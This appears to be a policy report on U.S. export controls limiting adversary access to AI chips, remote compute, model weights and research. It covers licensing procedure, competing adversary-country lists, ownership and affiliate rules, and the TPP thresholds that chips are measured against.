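# Restricting foreign adversaries' access to U.S. AI: controls on compute, models and research

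## What is restricted and how U.S. export law works

The United States limits what certain foreign countries, and the companies and people tied to them, can obtain from its artificial intelligence (AI) industry. China is the main target. The limits cover the specialised chips that AI systems run on, the rental of those chips over a network, some AI models, and computing and research that the U.S. government pays for. Most of these limits rest on export control law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers that law for goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses. The law developed around physical goods shipped across borders, and much of the difficulty with AI comes from applying it to things that aren't shipped, such as access to chips over a network.

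A Chinese company that wants a strong AI model can buy the chips, in which case the seller may need an export licence. It can rent the same chips in a data centre in a third country, so that no hardware reaches China. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November, covers this route. The company can also send questions to a U.S. model over the internet, and for eighteen days in June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence for foreigners' access to two such models. It can copy a model, either by stealing the files or by training its own model on the answers (distillation), which brings in trade-secret law and the provider's terms of service. Or it can learn from U.S. researchers, where most of what it reads is free for anyone to use and grant conditions govern some of the rest. Closing one route does not close the others, so anyone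 drafting a restriction has to know which route it closes.

### Chips, weights and queries

"Compute" is the industry's word for computing power. *Beyond Chips*, an analysis by the American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute, uses it for the chips and infrastructure that developers need to train, deploy and improve AI systems. Regulators focus on compute because China already has plenty of data, factories and skilled people, while advanced chips are scarce and the United States and a few allies dominate their supply chain. By the institute's figures, three U.S. firms accounted for 96 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025: Nvidia with 67 percent, Google with 18 and Amazon with 11.

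Developers use compute to train models and to run them. In training, thousands of chips process enormous quantities of text and other data, often for months, adjusting billions of numbers until the model's predictions are good. Running the model, called inference, uses those numbers to compute answers. Each answer takes very little computing, but a service with millions of users needs a great deal.

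A model's weights are the numbers produced by training, stored in a file. Anyone who obtains the file and has enough chips can run the model, alter it or pass it on, and the developer cannot take it back. Many companies therefore keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send queries and receive answers. The provider can log queries, refuse them or close the account, so API access is much easier to restrict later than a chip or a leaked file.

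### What counts as an export

An export control is a duty to get the government's permission before moving something, and "moving" covers much more than shipping. BIS sets out these duties in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA).

BIS's *Part 734*, which sets out the scope of the EAR, defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States in any manner, so emailing a controlled chip design to Shanghai is an export. A reexport is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user within one foreign country, such as when a data centre in Singapore sells its servers to another tenant in the same building. Goods that pass through one country on the way to another count as exports to their destination, so routing a shipment through a friendly country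 does not avoid the controls on that destination.

A deemed export takes place entirely inside the United States. If an engineer in California shows or describes a controlled chip design to a Chinese colleague, the law treats that as an export to China. The law uses the colleague's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer born in Wuhan who has since become a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The rule covers source code and "technology", roughly the information needed to develop, make or use an item. It does not cover object code, the compiled form of a program that computers run. If a company in Germany shows U.S. technology to an employee from a third country, BIS calls that a deemed reexport.

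Renting computing power does not fit these definitions well, because a customer in Beijing who runs a job on a server in Malaysia has received no chip. BIS dealt with this in the November 2026 rule by attaching the licence requirement to the hardware. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies from China and certain other countries.

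### From the item to the licence

BIS's *Part 732* sets out 29 steps for an exporter to follow. The steps depend on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. A hypothetical sale shows how these facts interact. A Californian firm designs an AI chip, a foundry in Taiwan makes it, and a Taiwanese server company sells it to a data centre in Japan. The chip never enters the United States, and the data centre's owner is a subsidiary of a company in Beijing.

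The seller first has to find out whether the item is "subject to the EAR", meaning within BIS's jurisdiction. That jurisdiction covers everything physically in the United States and U.S.-origin items anywhere in the world. It excludes published information and the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. Two rules can also make foreign-made items, such as chips from a Taiwanese foundry, subject to the EAR.

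One is the foreign direct product rule, which covers items based on the tools and know-how used to make them, whatever the items contain. A foreign-made product falls under the EAR if it is the direct product of specified U.S. technology or software, or if it comes from a plant, or an essential piece of equipment in a plant, that is itself the direct product of such technology or software. Testing equipment counts as essential equipment. Three of the five biggest makers of chipmaking equipment (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) are American, so it would be hard to find an advanced foundry that uses none of their machines. There are several foreign direct product rules, each with its own list of products and its own list of destinations or users. The rule for chipmaking equipment applies only to goods bound for Macau or a country under a U.S. arms embargo, such as China. The rule for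 advanced computing chips applies to any destination in the world, and it covers the Taiwanese chip.

Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made item that contains controlled U.S. parts or software stays outside the EAR if that content is worth 25 percent or less of the item's total value, or 10 percent or less if the item is going to one of the few countries under the tightest controls, such as Iran. For example, a $200,000 laboratory instrument with $40,000 of controlled U.S. components has 20 percent U.S. content, so the rule brings it under the EAR if it is going to Iran but not if it is going to China, where the 25 percent threshold applies. For some sensitive goods, including certain chipmaking equipment, BIS sets no threshold, so any controlled U.S. content brings the item under the EAR. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026),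 reports that the same is true under the new control on data centres. An item below the threshold can still fall under a foreign direct product rule, so the exporter has to check both.

Exporters next classify their own goods using the Commerce Control List, which gives each controlled type of item an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and lists the reasons for control under that number. Advanced AI chips are 3A090, and computers containing them are 4A090. Anything subject to the EAR but not on the list is classified as EAR99. Exporters can also ask BIS to classify an item, and BIS has a duty to answer. An exporter who misclassifies an item still needs any licence it requires.

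After finding the number, the seller looks up the destination. For most items, the seller uses the Country Chart, a grid of countries against reasons for control, where an X means that the exporter needs a licence. For advanced chips, BIS instead names the restricted destinations in the text of the regulations. Japan is not among them, so the sale could go ahead if destination were the only test.

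In this sale, however, the Taiwanese seller needs a U.S. licence to send a Taiwanese-made chip to Japan, because the buyer's ultimate parent, the company at the top of its ownership chain, is in Beijing. According to BIS, exporters need a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in Macau or a country under a U.S. arms embargo, such as China.

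Even if the owner is purely Japanese, the seller must still consider the use. The EAR contain ten general prohibitions. Three depend on the item's classification and the country. The other seven concern conduct, such as dealing with someone under a BIS denial order, supplying a forbidden end use, or going ahead with a deal while knowing that a violation is about to occur. Unless the EAR specify otherwise, those seven apply to every item under the EAR, including EAR99 goods. Checking EAR99 items against them is the easiest step to skip, and Howard University's *Export Control Decision Tree* (2026), a one-page version of the official flow chart, has a separate branch for it.

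A seller that needs a licence may not have to apply for one, because the EAR include licence exceptions, which are standing permissions for defined cases. These exceptions generally do not override the seven prohibitions on conduct. BIS can also notify a particular company directly that its exports need a licence. According to BIS, only a relatively small percentage of exports and reexports under the EAR require a licence application.

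### How the government decides an application

BIS shares export control decisions with other agencies. The U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls*, a section of ECRA, requires the President to rely on the secretaries of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Defense, State and Energy may review any license application, and BIS's *Part 750* sets a timetable for their reviews and successive levels of appeal for disagreements.

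| Stage | Calendar days allowed |
|---|---|
| BIS checks the application, then decides it or refers it to the other departments | 9 |
| The departments send their recommendations | 30 |
| The chair of the Operating Committee, a body of officials, settles any disagreement | 14 |
| A dissenting department may appeal | 5 |
| The Advisory Committee on Export Policy votes | 11 |
| A dissenting department may appeal | 5 |
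| The Export Administration Review Board, under the Commerce Secretary, votes | 11 |
| A dissenting department may appeal to the President | 5 |

The stages add up to 90 days, which is also the overall limit for resolving an application or sending it to the President. Applications can take longer because the limit excludes time when BIS is waiting for an applicant's answers, checking the foreign buyer through government channels, seeking assurances from the buyer's government or consulting other countries.

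A department that sends no reasoned recommendation within its 30 days counts as having no objection, so it needs to be able to see the whole file. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025), the information on an application was scattered across several places, and the Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress, urged BIS to give the other departments easy access to all of it.

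If BIS intends to refuse a licence, it must notify the applicant within five days of the decision, cite the legal basis, and give specific reasons so far as national security and foreign policy allow. The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS tells the applicant that it has changed its decision, the refusal becomes final on the 45th day after the notice, and the applicant then has 45 days to appeal. An approval covers only the items, uses and parties in the application, and a false or misleading statement in the application makes the licence void from the day of issue.

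### Laws outside the export regulations

Other laws and rules also restrict foreign access to U.S. AI. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President block transactions and freeze property after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control runs sanctions under the Act, which can bar dealings even when no export-controlled item is transferred. Federal agencies attach conditions to research grants that limit universities' foreign ties in ways export rules do not. Public computing facilities can reject applicants under their eligibility rules without finding that an export would occur. Criminal trade secret law punishes theft, including theft that benefits a foreign government, but mostly after the secret has been taken. The agencies that administer these laws and rules work under different statutes and definitions,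 and permission under one does not excuse a violation of another.

### The rules since 2022

- October 2022: BIS begins the present series of controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, aimed at China's ability to develop frontier AI.
- January 2025: in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorts countries into tiers and also covers some model weights.
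- May 2025: the Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the rule. The text stays in the regulations, and Morrison Foerster describe eighteen months of uncertainty about which parts still counted.
- 12 June 2026: the Commerce Department requires a licence for any foreign person's access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the U.S. developer Anthropic. The American Action Forum reports that officials were worried about the models' cyber capabilities and a way around their safeguards. The department withdraws the requirement on 30 June.
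- 19 November 2026: BIS's rule on remote access takes effect. It formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and deletes the classification for model weights, ECCN 4E091, but keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Older copies of the EAR still show the control on weights.

The November 2026 BIS rule calls AI chips "SI semiconductors", where SI stands for "super intelligence". Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), told federal agencies on 29 September to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence" in their non-statutory documents. According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the order uses the existing statutory definition of AI and leaves earlier statutes and regulations unchanged, though it also asks the President's science adviser to propose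 a new definition for Congress. An "SI chip" is therefore an ordinary AI chip, and the term doesn't imply superhuman ability. Agencies have not switched completely. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on the websites of the State and Energy departments in December. The statutes still say "artificial intelligence", and this report uses "AI".

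## Defining who is a foreign adversary

Anyone drafting a restriction on foreign access has to decide which countries it covers and what connection to those countries brings a person or company under it. The second decision is harder. Every major U.S. list includes China, but a Chinese-owned company in Singapore or a Chinese student in California falls under some U.S. rules and not others.

### Which countries

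U.S. law has no single list of foreign adversaries. The five lists that matter most for AI were created to address quite different problems. Commerce's list of "foreign adversaries", in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination of foreign adversaries*, applies only to a set of rules about risky foreign technology in U.S. supply chains. "Covered nation" comes from the U.S. Code's *Acquisition of sensitive materials from non-allied foreign nations*, which stops the Defense Department from buying magnets and tungsten from hostile countries. Other statutes have since adopted the term. Congress defined "foreign country of concern" in a 2022 law on research security. Another section of that law, the U.S. Code's *Person or entity of concern prohibition*, bars companies on the Pentagon's lists of Chinese military companies from certain federal research programmes.

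The controls on AI chips rely on Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a U.S. arms embargo, which appears in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. The Justice Department uses a separate list, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination of countries of concern*, for its rule restricting foreign access to Americans' sensitive data.

| List | Countries | Who can change it | Hong Kong and Macau |
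|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign adversaries (15 CFR 791.4) | China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro | The Commerce Secretary, with immediate effect and no public comment | Both named as part of China |
| Covered nations (10 U.S.C. 4872) | China, Iran, North Korea, Russia | Only Congress | Not mentioned |
| Foreign countries of concern (42 U.S.C. 19237) | The same four, plus any the Secretary of State adds | The Secretary of State can add countries; only Congress can remove the original four | Not mentioned |
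| Country Group D:5 (EAR) | China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Venezuela and others, such as Belarus, Iraq and Libya | The State Department, through its arms embargo list | BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China; Macau has its own entry outside D:5 |
| Countries of concern (28 CFR Part 202) | China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Venezuela | The Attorney General, if State and Commerce agree | Both named as part of China |

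The lists agree on China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Cuba is a foreign adversary but not a covered nation. Commerce lists Maduro rather than Venezuela, so a software firm does not count as a foreign adversary merely because it is in Caracas. The statute on U.S. investment abroad, reproduced by CounselStack, covers Venezuela "under the regime of Nicolas Maduro Moros", so it is arguable whether the statute would cover the country under any other government. Fenwick's *Regulatory Impact of Arms Embargo Country Designations* also lists Afghanistan and Nicaragua in D:5, though they rarely come up in arguments about AI.

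When a rule relies on another agency's list of countries, changes to that list also change whom the rule covers. In October 2025 the White House announced that the United States would lift its arms embargo on Cambodia, and the State Department changed its list on 7 November. According to Mondaq's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues Final Rule Removing Cambodia*, BIS updated D:5 to match on 3 February 2026, although the State Department's list prevails whenever the two differ. The decision about arms sales therefore meant that the headquarters test for AI chips no longer covered companies based in Cambodia.

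Cross-references can also become outdated. The CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, also uses the phrase "foreign country of concern", but defines it differently, as covered nations plus any country the Commerce Secretary adds. Its definition in the U.S. Code cites subsection (d) of the covered-nation statute. Congress has since moved the definitions to subsection (f), and subsection (d) now deals with delegating authority inside the Pentagon. A court would probably work out what Congress meant, but a drafter can avoid the problem by citing the defined term and the section, without the subsection.

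A definition meant to cover Hong Kong and Macau needs to name them. U.S. law treated Hong Kong separately from mainland China for many purposes until 2020, and a statute that refers only to the People's Republic of China leaves open whether either territory is included. The chip rules use the phrase "Country Group D:5 or Macau" throughout because D:5 alone would leave Macau out.

### What ties a person or company to a country

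The simplest tie to an adversary country is location, which an exporter can check on the shipping papers. A rule based on location covers everyone in the country, including a French bank's office in Shanghai, but not a Chinese company's servers in Malaysia. Buyers can evade it by having goods forwarded through a third country or by renting computers there. In response, BIS's November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt.

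A headquarters test depends on where a company is based rather than where goods are shipped. The term "headquarters" is imprecise because many large Chinese technology companies are incorporated in the Cayman Islands but managed from Beijing or Hangzhou. Commerce's supply-chain rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions*, therefore apply if a company has its headquarters or principal place of business in a foreign adversary country, or is organized under that country's law. None of these tests covers a separately incorporated subsidiary in another country. A company can also move its head office to Singapore and keep its engineers in China. The principal-place-of-business test makes it harder to avoid the rules this way, but it still leaves officials and exporters arguing over what a company's main business is.

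The ultimate-parent test for AI chips covers foreign subsidiaries, and since November 2026 BIS has also applied it to the customers of foreign data centres. It works less well when no company is clearly the ultimate parent. A joint venture may have three equal owners. A Chinese investor may personally own a Singapore holding company, in which case the highest company in the chain is Singaporean. To escape the test, a group could try to put a new foreign holding company above the old parent or sell the subsidiary to a friendly buyer.

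An ownership threshold avoids the question of who is at the top by adding up shares. The Justice Department's data rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data*, covers a foreign company if covered persons together own at least 50 percent of it, directly or through other companies. One of the department's examples shows how far this goes:

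- A person living in China owns 50 percent of company A.
- Company A owns all of companies B and C.
- B owns 20 percent of company D, and C owns 30 percent.

Company A is covered, so B and C are too. B and C together hold 50 percent of D, so D is also covered. The person in China has an economic stake of only 25 percent in D (half of A's 50 percent), but coverage depends on whether covered owners hold at least half of the company at each level, not on the percentages multiplied down the chain.

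A majority-ownership test can miss an owner who holds 49 percent. To get below the threshold, an owner can sell a small stake to an ally or put shares in someone else's name, and can keep control by contract. Commerce's supply-chain rules cover these arrangements by adding a control test. A "dominant minority" of the votes, board seats, a special share or even an informal agreement can be enough, whether or not the owner ever uses the power. The test closes the gap in principle, but an exporter filling an order can look up a shareholding much more easily than an informal agreement.

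Nationality is easy to check, but the rules apply it differently. Commerce's supply-chain rules cover citizens and residents of a foreign adversary unless they are also U.S. citizens or permanent residents. The Treasury's investment rules exempt the same two groups in the Code of Federal Regulations section *Person of a country of concern*. The deemed-export rule counts only a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. A Russian engineer who becomes a Canadian citizen and keeps her Russian citizenship is therefore Canadian under that rule but still a Russian citizen under the supply-chain rules. The Justice Department uses residence instead of citizenship. It treats a Chinese citizen in the United States as a U.S. person, and it covers a Russian citizen who lives mainly in the European Union only if that person works for a covered employer or the Attorney General has designated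 them.

Nationality is poor evidence of whom someone works for. A nationality test covers people who left China because they opposed its government, but misses a Canadian paid by a Chinese intelligence service. An adversary can evade it simply by recruiting someone of another nationality. Congress has also limited its use in research: under the 2022 law, federal agencies' research security policies may not "target, stigmatize, or discriminate" on the basis of race, ethnicity or national origin. Citizenship and national origin are legally distinct, but an agency that barred all Chinese citizens from a programme could expect a challenge. The Commerce Department's June 2026 directive on two Anthropic models went much further, covering foreigners of every nationality.

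A test based on whether someone works for a foreign government is closer to what officials worry about. Commerce's supply-chain rules cover a foreign adversary's employees and agents, anyone acting at its request, and anyone working for an organisation that it mostly funds. The last category includes a French professor employed by a Chinese state university. The Justice Department's rule covers foreigners abroad who work for a covered company, such as a Brazilian in São Paulo who sells phones for a firm headquartered in Shenzhen. These ties are hard to detect. A university can ask a visiting researcher about employers and funding, but it has no register of people who do favours for a ministry, and someone with no such tie on arrival can acquire one later. The test therefore works better as a duty to disclose, with penalties for lying, than as a way to screen people on arrival.

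### Lists of names

The government can also skip general tests and name the people and companies it wants to restrict. The Attorney General can designate someone under the data rule. According to the Justice Department guidance in UW Research's *Covered Persons*, the designation still applies inside the United States and can cover a U.S. person. The most important list for AI is BIS's Entity List, which dates from February 1997. It was originally meant to stop nuclear proliferation and now covers activities contrary to U.S. national security or foreign policy.

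A committee from Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and sometimes the Treasury decides who goes on the Entity List. It needs specific facts giving reasonable cause to believe that a foreign company, institute or person has been involved in activities contrary to U.S. national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. A majority can add a name, but removing or changing an entry takes a unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a company on the list. Each entry sets out which items need a licence and the policy for reviewing applications, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) describes as usually a presumption of denial.

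Exporters like lists of names because they can search them. But an unlisted company can buy freely unless another control applies, no matter how close its ties to a listed one. BIS has long applied entries to a listed company's branches in the same country, since a branch is legally the same company, but not to subsidiaries, which are legally distinct. A listed Chinese company's sales office in Malaysia also fell outside the entry unless BIS listed the office too or had information that the goods were going to the listed company. Listed companies could therefore order through a new company, then set up another once BIS discovered and listed the first.

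### The Affiliates Rule

BIS tried to end this cycle on 30 September 2025 with *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule. Any foreign company at least 50 percent owned by listed entities, directly or indirectly, would automatically face the same restrictions. BIS applied the same approach to its list of military end users and to certain people under Treasury sanctions. It copied the threshold from a rule that the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control has used for years.

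Where a company had several listed owners, the strictest of their licence terms applied. In BIS's example, company A needs a licence for everything under the EAR, with a presumption of denial, while company B needs one only for items on the Commerce Control List, with case-by-case review. A owns 35 percent of company C, and B owns 15 percent. C comes under A's terms, and would even if the stakes were reversed. A company half owned by C would also come under A's terms.

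Exporters had to find out who owned their customers. BIS could hold them liable for supplying a restricted affiliate even if they did not know who owned it, though what they knew would affect the penalty. An exporter who knew that a listed company held a stake in a customer, but not how large the stake was, had to determine its size, apply for a licence or find a licence exception. A large minority stake or shared board members called for more checking but did not automatically require a licence. The rule did not cover companies organised in the United States. Foreign affiliates could ask BIS to exclude them. A temporary general licence gave affiliates in many allied countries and some joint ventures elsewhere about sixty days to adjust.

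The Affiliates Rule affected established businesses such as Nexperia, a Dutch maker of basic chips that the car industry buys in large numbers. According to Morgan Lewis' *Dutch and German Regulators Scrutinize Nexperia Transactions Amid US Export Pressures* (2025), the Chinese company Wingtech bought Nexperia in 2019, and BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. Nexperia itself was not on the list, but the Affiliates Rule extended Wingtech's restrictions to it. *Nexperia hit by expanded US restrictions* (Van Gerven, 2025) reported that the company planned to appeal and that it had called the measures "too broad and too heavy-handed".

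The Dutch government had seized control of Nexperia from Wingtech at almost the same time. According to Morningstar's *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner*, U.S. officials had warned the Dutch government that Nexperia would be put on a trade blacklist unless its Chinese owner left. DW reported that a Dutch ministry spokesperson had told Reuters the timing was "purely coincidental". China then moved to halt exports of Nexperia's chips, carmakers feared a shortage, and in November the Dutch government returned control to Wingtech.

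By then the Affiliates Rule was part of a larger bargain with China. On 9 October 2025 China announced a licensing regime for rare earths, metals used in magnets and many electronic parts. Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview, which Kharon quotes, that the United States would suspend the rule for a year in return for a suspension of China's regime. The law firm ArentFox Schiff noted that the announcement came from the Treasury rather than from BIS, which had issued the rule. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) then suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 and provided for it to return automatically a year later.

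The ownership test did not return. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports that Bessent announced a two-month extension of the truce on 23 September 2026, after meeting Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), published on 9 November, stayed the rule until 10 January 2027. China made matching moves the same day. AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) lists among them waivers of export controls on certain critical minerals and a continued pause on measures against 27 entries for U.S. firms on two Chinese blacklists, all until 10 January. The ownership test will return then unless the governments extend the truce again or BIS changes the rule. While the rule is stayed, an exporter applying the Entity List needs to know whether the customer is legally distinct from a listed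 company, which the customer's ownership does not settle.

### Is an ownership test worth having?

BIS argued for an ownership rule mainly because of shell companies. People can register a new company far faster than a committee of several departments can list it, so a list without an ownership rule will always lag behind new companies. A majority owner can also usually tell a subsidiary what to do with its goods. BIS added that exporters already trace ownership to comply with Treasury sanctions, and that using the same threshold would spare them from learning a second system.

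That last point is weaker for foreign companies. The Treasury's basic prohibitions apply to U.S. persons and to dealings in the United States, while the EAR apply to U.S. items anywhere in the world, so a distributor in Taiwan may never have needed to trace its customers' owners. BIS conceded that the government's searchable screening list would no longer contain every restricted company, and that ownership records are hard to get in some countries. It expected the rule to cause only about 245 extra licence applications a year. That figure leaves out most of the cost, because exporters have to investigate many customers who turn out not to need a licence. Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* expected extra burdens for banks as well as exporters and advised both to use the suspension to prepare.

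The 50 percent threshold also treats very different companies alike. It fits a trading firm that a listed company set up last month, where the risk of diversion is obvious, much better than it fits Nexperia, which had customers and factories long before Wingtech bought it. Nexperia could have asked for an exclusion, but that would have meant changing Wingtech's entry, which takes a unanimous vote. If a listed company cuts its stake in an affiliate to 49 percent, the automatic restriction no longer applies, and BIS has to investigate and list the affiliate individually. BIS asked for comments on a lower threshold, which would require listed owners to give up more of their stake to avoid the restriction but would also cover more companies they do not control.

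On balance, the argument about shells is persuasive, and an ownership rule with a quick exemption process for established businesses would keep most of the benefit. Using the rule as a bargaining chip is a separate problem. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, lists the suspension of the affiliates rule among the U.S. steps that accompanied China's own extensions. The United States did gain something by suspending the rule, since China's rare-earth controls threatened supply chains around the world. But exporters have little reason to pay for ownership screening when the requirement may be suspended for another two months, and listed companies have had more than a year to rearrange their shareholdings before it returns.

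### Four cases

The first of four hypothetical parties is a cloud company that operates from Singapore and is 60 percent owned by a private company in Beijing that is not on the Entity List. The second is a Chinese citizen who lives in Texas as a U.S. permanent resident. The third is another Chinese citizen, who is studying for a doctorate in California on a student visa. The fourth is a French company wholly owned by a Chinese company on the Entity List. Neither individual works for, or takes instructions from, the Chinese government or a Chinese company.

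| Tie | Singapore cloud company | Permanent resident | Doctoral student | French subsidiary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Located in a listed country | No | No | No | No |
| Own headquarters in a listed country | No | Not applicable | Not applicable | No |
| Ultimate parent in a listed country | Yes | Not applicable | Not applicable | Yes |
| At least 50 percent covered ownership | Yes | Not applicable | Not applicable | Yes |
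| Nationality | Not applicable | Usually exempt | Yes | Not applicable |
| Acting for a foreign government | Only if Beijing directs it | No | No | Only if Beijing directs it |
| Entity List, December 2026 | No | No | No | No |
| Entity List, if the Affiliates Rule returns | No | No | No | Yes |

The Singapore company needs a licence to receive advanced AI chips because of its parent and, since November 2026, also because of its location. The Justice Department's data rule and Commerce's supply-chain rules cover it too. If the same Beijing company owned 60 percent of a cloud company organised only in Delaware, the data rule would not cover the cloud company unless the Attorney General designated it, and the Affiliates Rule would not apply even if the parent were listed. Commerce's supply-chain rules would still cover it, because they apply to Chinese-controlled companies wherever they are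 organised. The 2022 research law is harder to apply to either company, because it depends on whether a covered nation's government owns, controls or has jurisdiction over the company, and having a private Chinese parent is not enough to decide that.

The permanent resident is a U.S. person under the data rule, and an employer can show controlled chip designs to her without making a deemed export. Showing the same designs to the student would count as an export to China, but sharing published work or ordinary fundamental research with her would not. The student also meets the nationality test in Commerce's supply-chain rules, but she is a U.S. person under the data rule while she stays in the country. If she moves back to Shanghai after graduating, the data rule will cover her. If she gets permanent residence instead, she will no longer meet the nationality tests, even though her citizenship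 has not changed.

The French subsidiary cannot receive an advanced AI chip without a licence because its ultimate parent is in China. It can buy an ordinary U.S. office server that needs no licence for France, even though its parent might need a licence for the same machine, depending on the parent's entry. If the Affiliates Rule comes back in January, the seller will need a licence to supply the subsidiary with anything the parent's entry covers, which for some listed companies is everything subject to the EAR.

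## Licensing the shipment of AI chips

The Singapore cloud company and the French subsidiary need a licence only for chips that BIS counts as advanced. BIS calculates this mostly from figures that chipmakers publish, so a buyer or seller can usually check whether a chip counts.

### How BIS measures a chip

AI chips spend most of their time multiplying pairs of numbers and adding each result to a running total, a step that engineers call a multiply-accumulate. BIS's main measure, total processing performance (TPP), combines the number of these steps per second with the precision of the numbers:

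TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulates per second, and bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. The formula includes a 2 because each multiply-accumulate is a multiplication plus an addition. Data sheets usually count these as two operations, so in practice TPP is the advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length. If a chip supports several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result.

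Nvidia's H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. It runs half as fast on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Nvidia also advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but that figure assumes the chip can skip numbers that are zero. BIS uses the lower "dense" figure, so an exporter who uses the higher one will get double the correct TPP.

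| Chip | Peak dense speed (trillions of operations per second) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A800 | 624 at 8 bits | 4,992 | about 2,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 at 8 bits | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H100 and H800 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 at 8 bits | 20,920 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 at 8 bits | 36,000 | 8,000 |
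| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 800 at 16 bits | about 12,800 | 3,200 |

These speeds come from the manufacturers' published specifications. Memory bandwidth, which TPP leaves out, is how fast a chip can read data from its memory.

If TPP were the only test, a company could build many small chips, each below the limit, and wire them together. BIS therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the parts of the chip made with advanced manufacturing processes. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. BIS set the thresholds in ECCN 3A090 in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023).

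| Classification | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 to under 4,800 | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The 5.92 figure is roughly the density of a chip with a TPP of 4,800 and an area of 811 square millimetres, which is close to the largest piece of silicon chipmakers can print. A smaller chip built just as efficiently has the same density, so splitting a big chip into pieces doesn't lower the density. A designer can lower it by making the chip larger than necessary, but that wastes expensive silicon.

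Exporters need a licence to send chips in either class to China. For 3A090.b chips, the 2023 rule created an exception that let exporters ship if they first notified BIS and BIS cleared the sale. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming cards, are outside both classes if their TPP is below 4,800. A third class, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that chipmakers package alongside AI processors.

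### Chips designed for the Chinese market

Chipmakers know exactly what they can sell because the U.S. thresholds are published, and Nvidia has designed several chips around those limits. The October 2022 controls covered a chip only if it had both high processing speed and a fast interconnect, the link that carries data between chips. A slower interconnect mainly hampers training, when thousands of chips must work together. Nvidia's A100 met both tests, with an interconnect of 600 gigabytes per second. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing speed but an interconnect of 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 was a similarly modified version of the H100, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

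BIS dropped the interconnect test in October 2023, and its new thresholds covered both chips. Nvidia then produced the H20, which narrowly misses both 3A090.b tests. Its TPP is 2,368, below the threshold of 2,400, and its density is about 2.9, below the threshold of 3.2.

BIS based its licensing thresholds only on processing speed. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's processing speed but faster memory, which makes it poor for training but much better for running models. To produce each new word, a chip may have to read billions of model weights from memory, so memory bandwidth often limits the speed more than processing does.

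In April 2025 the government told Nvidia directly that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The company took a charge of about $4.5 billion, mostly for inventory and purchase orders it could no longer use. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes how the administration reversed course three months later. A letter to one company closes a loophole within days, whereas BIS took a year to issue a new rule in response to the A800. But a chipmaker that has followed the published thresholds can't predict such a letter, and its competitors may not know the letter's terms.

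### The January 2026 policy for China

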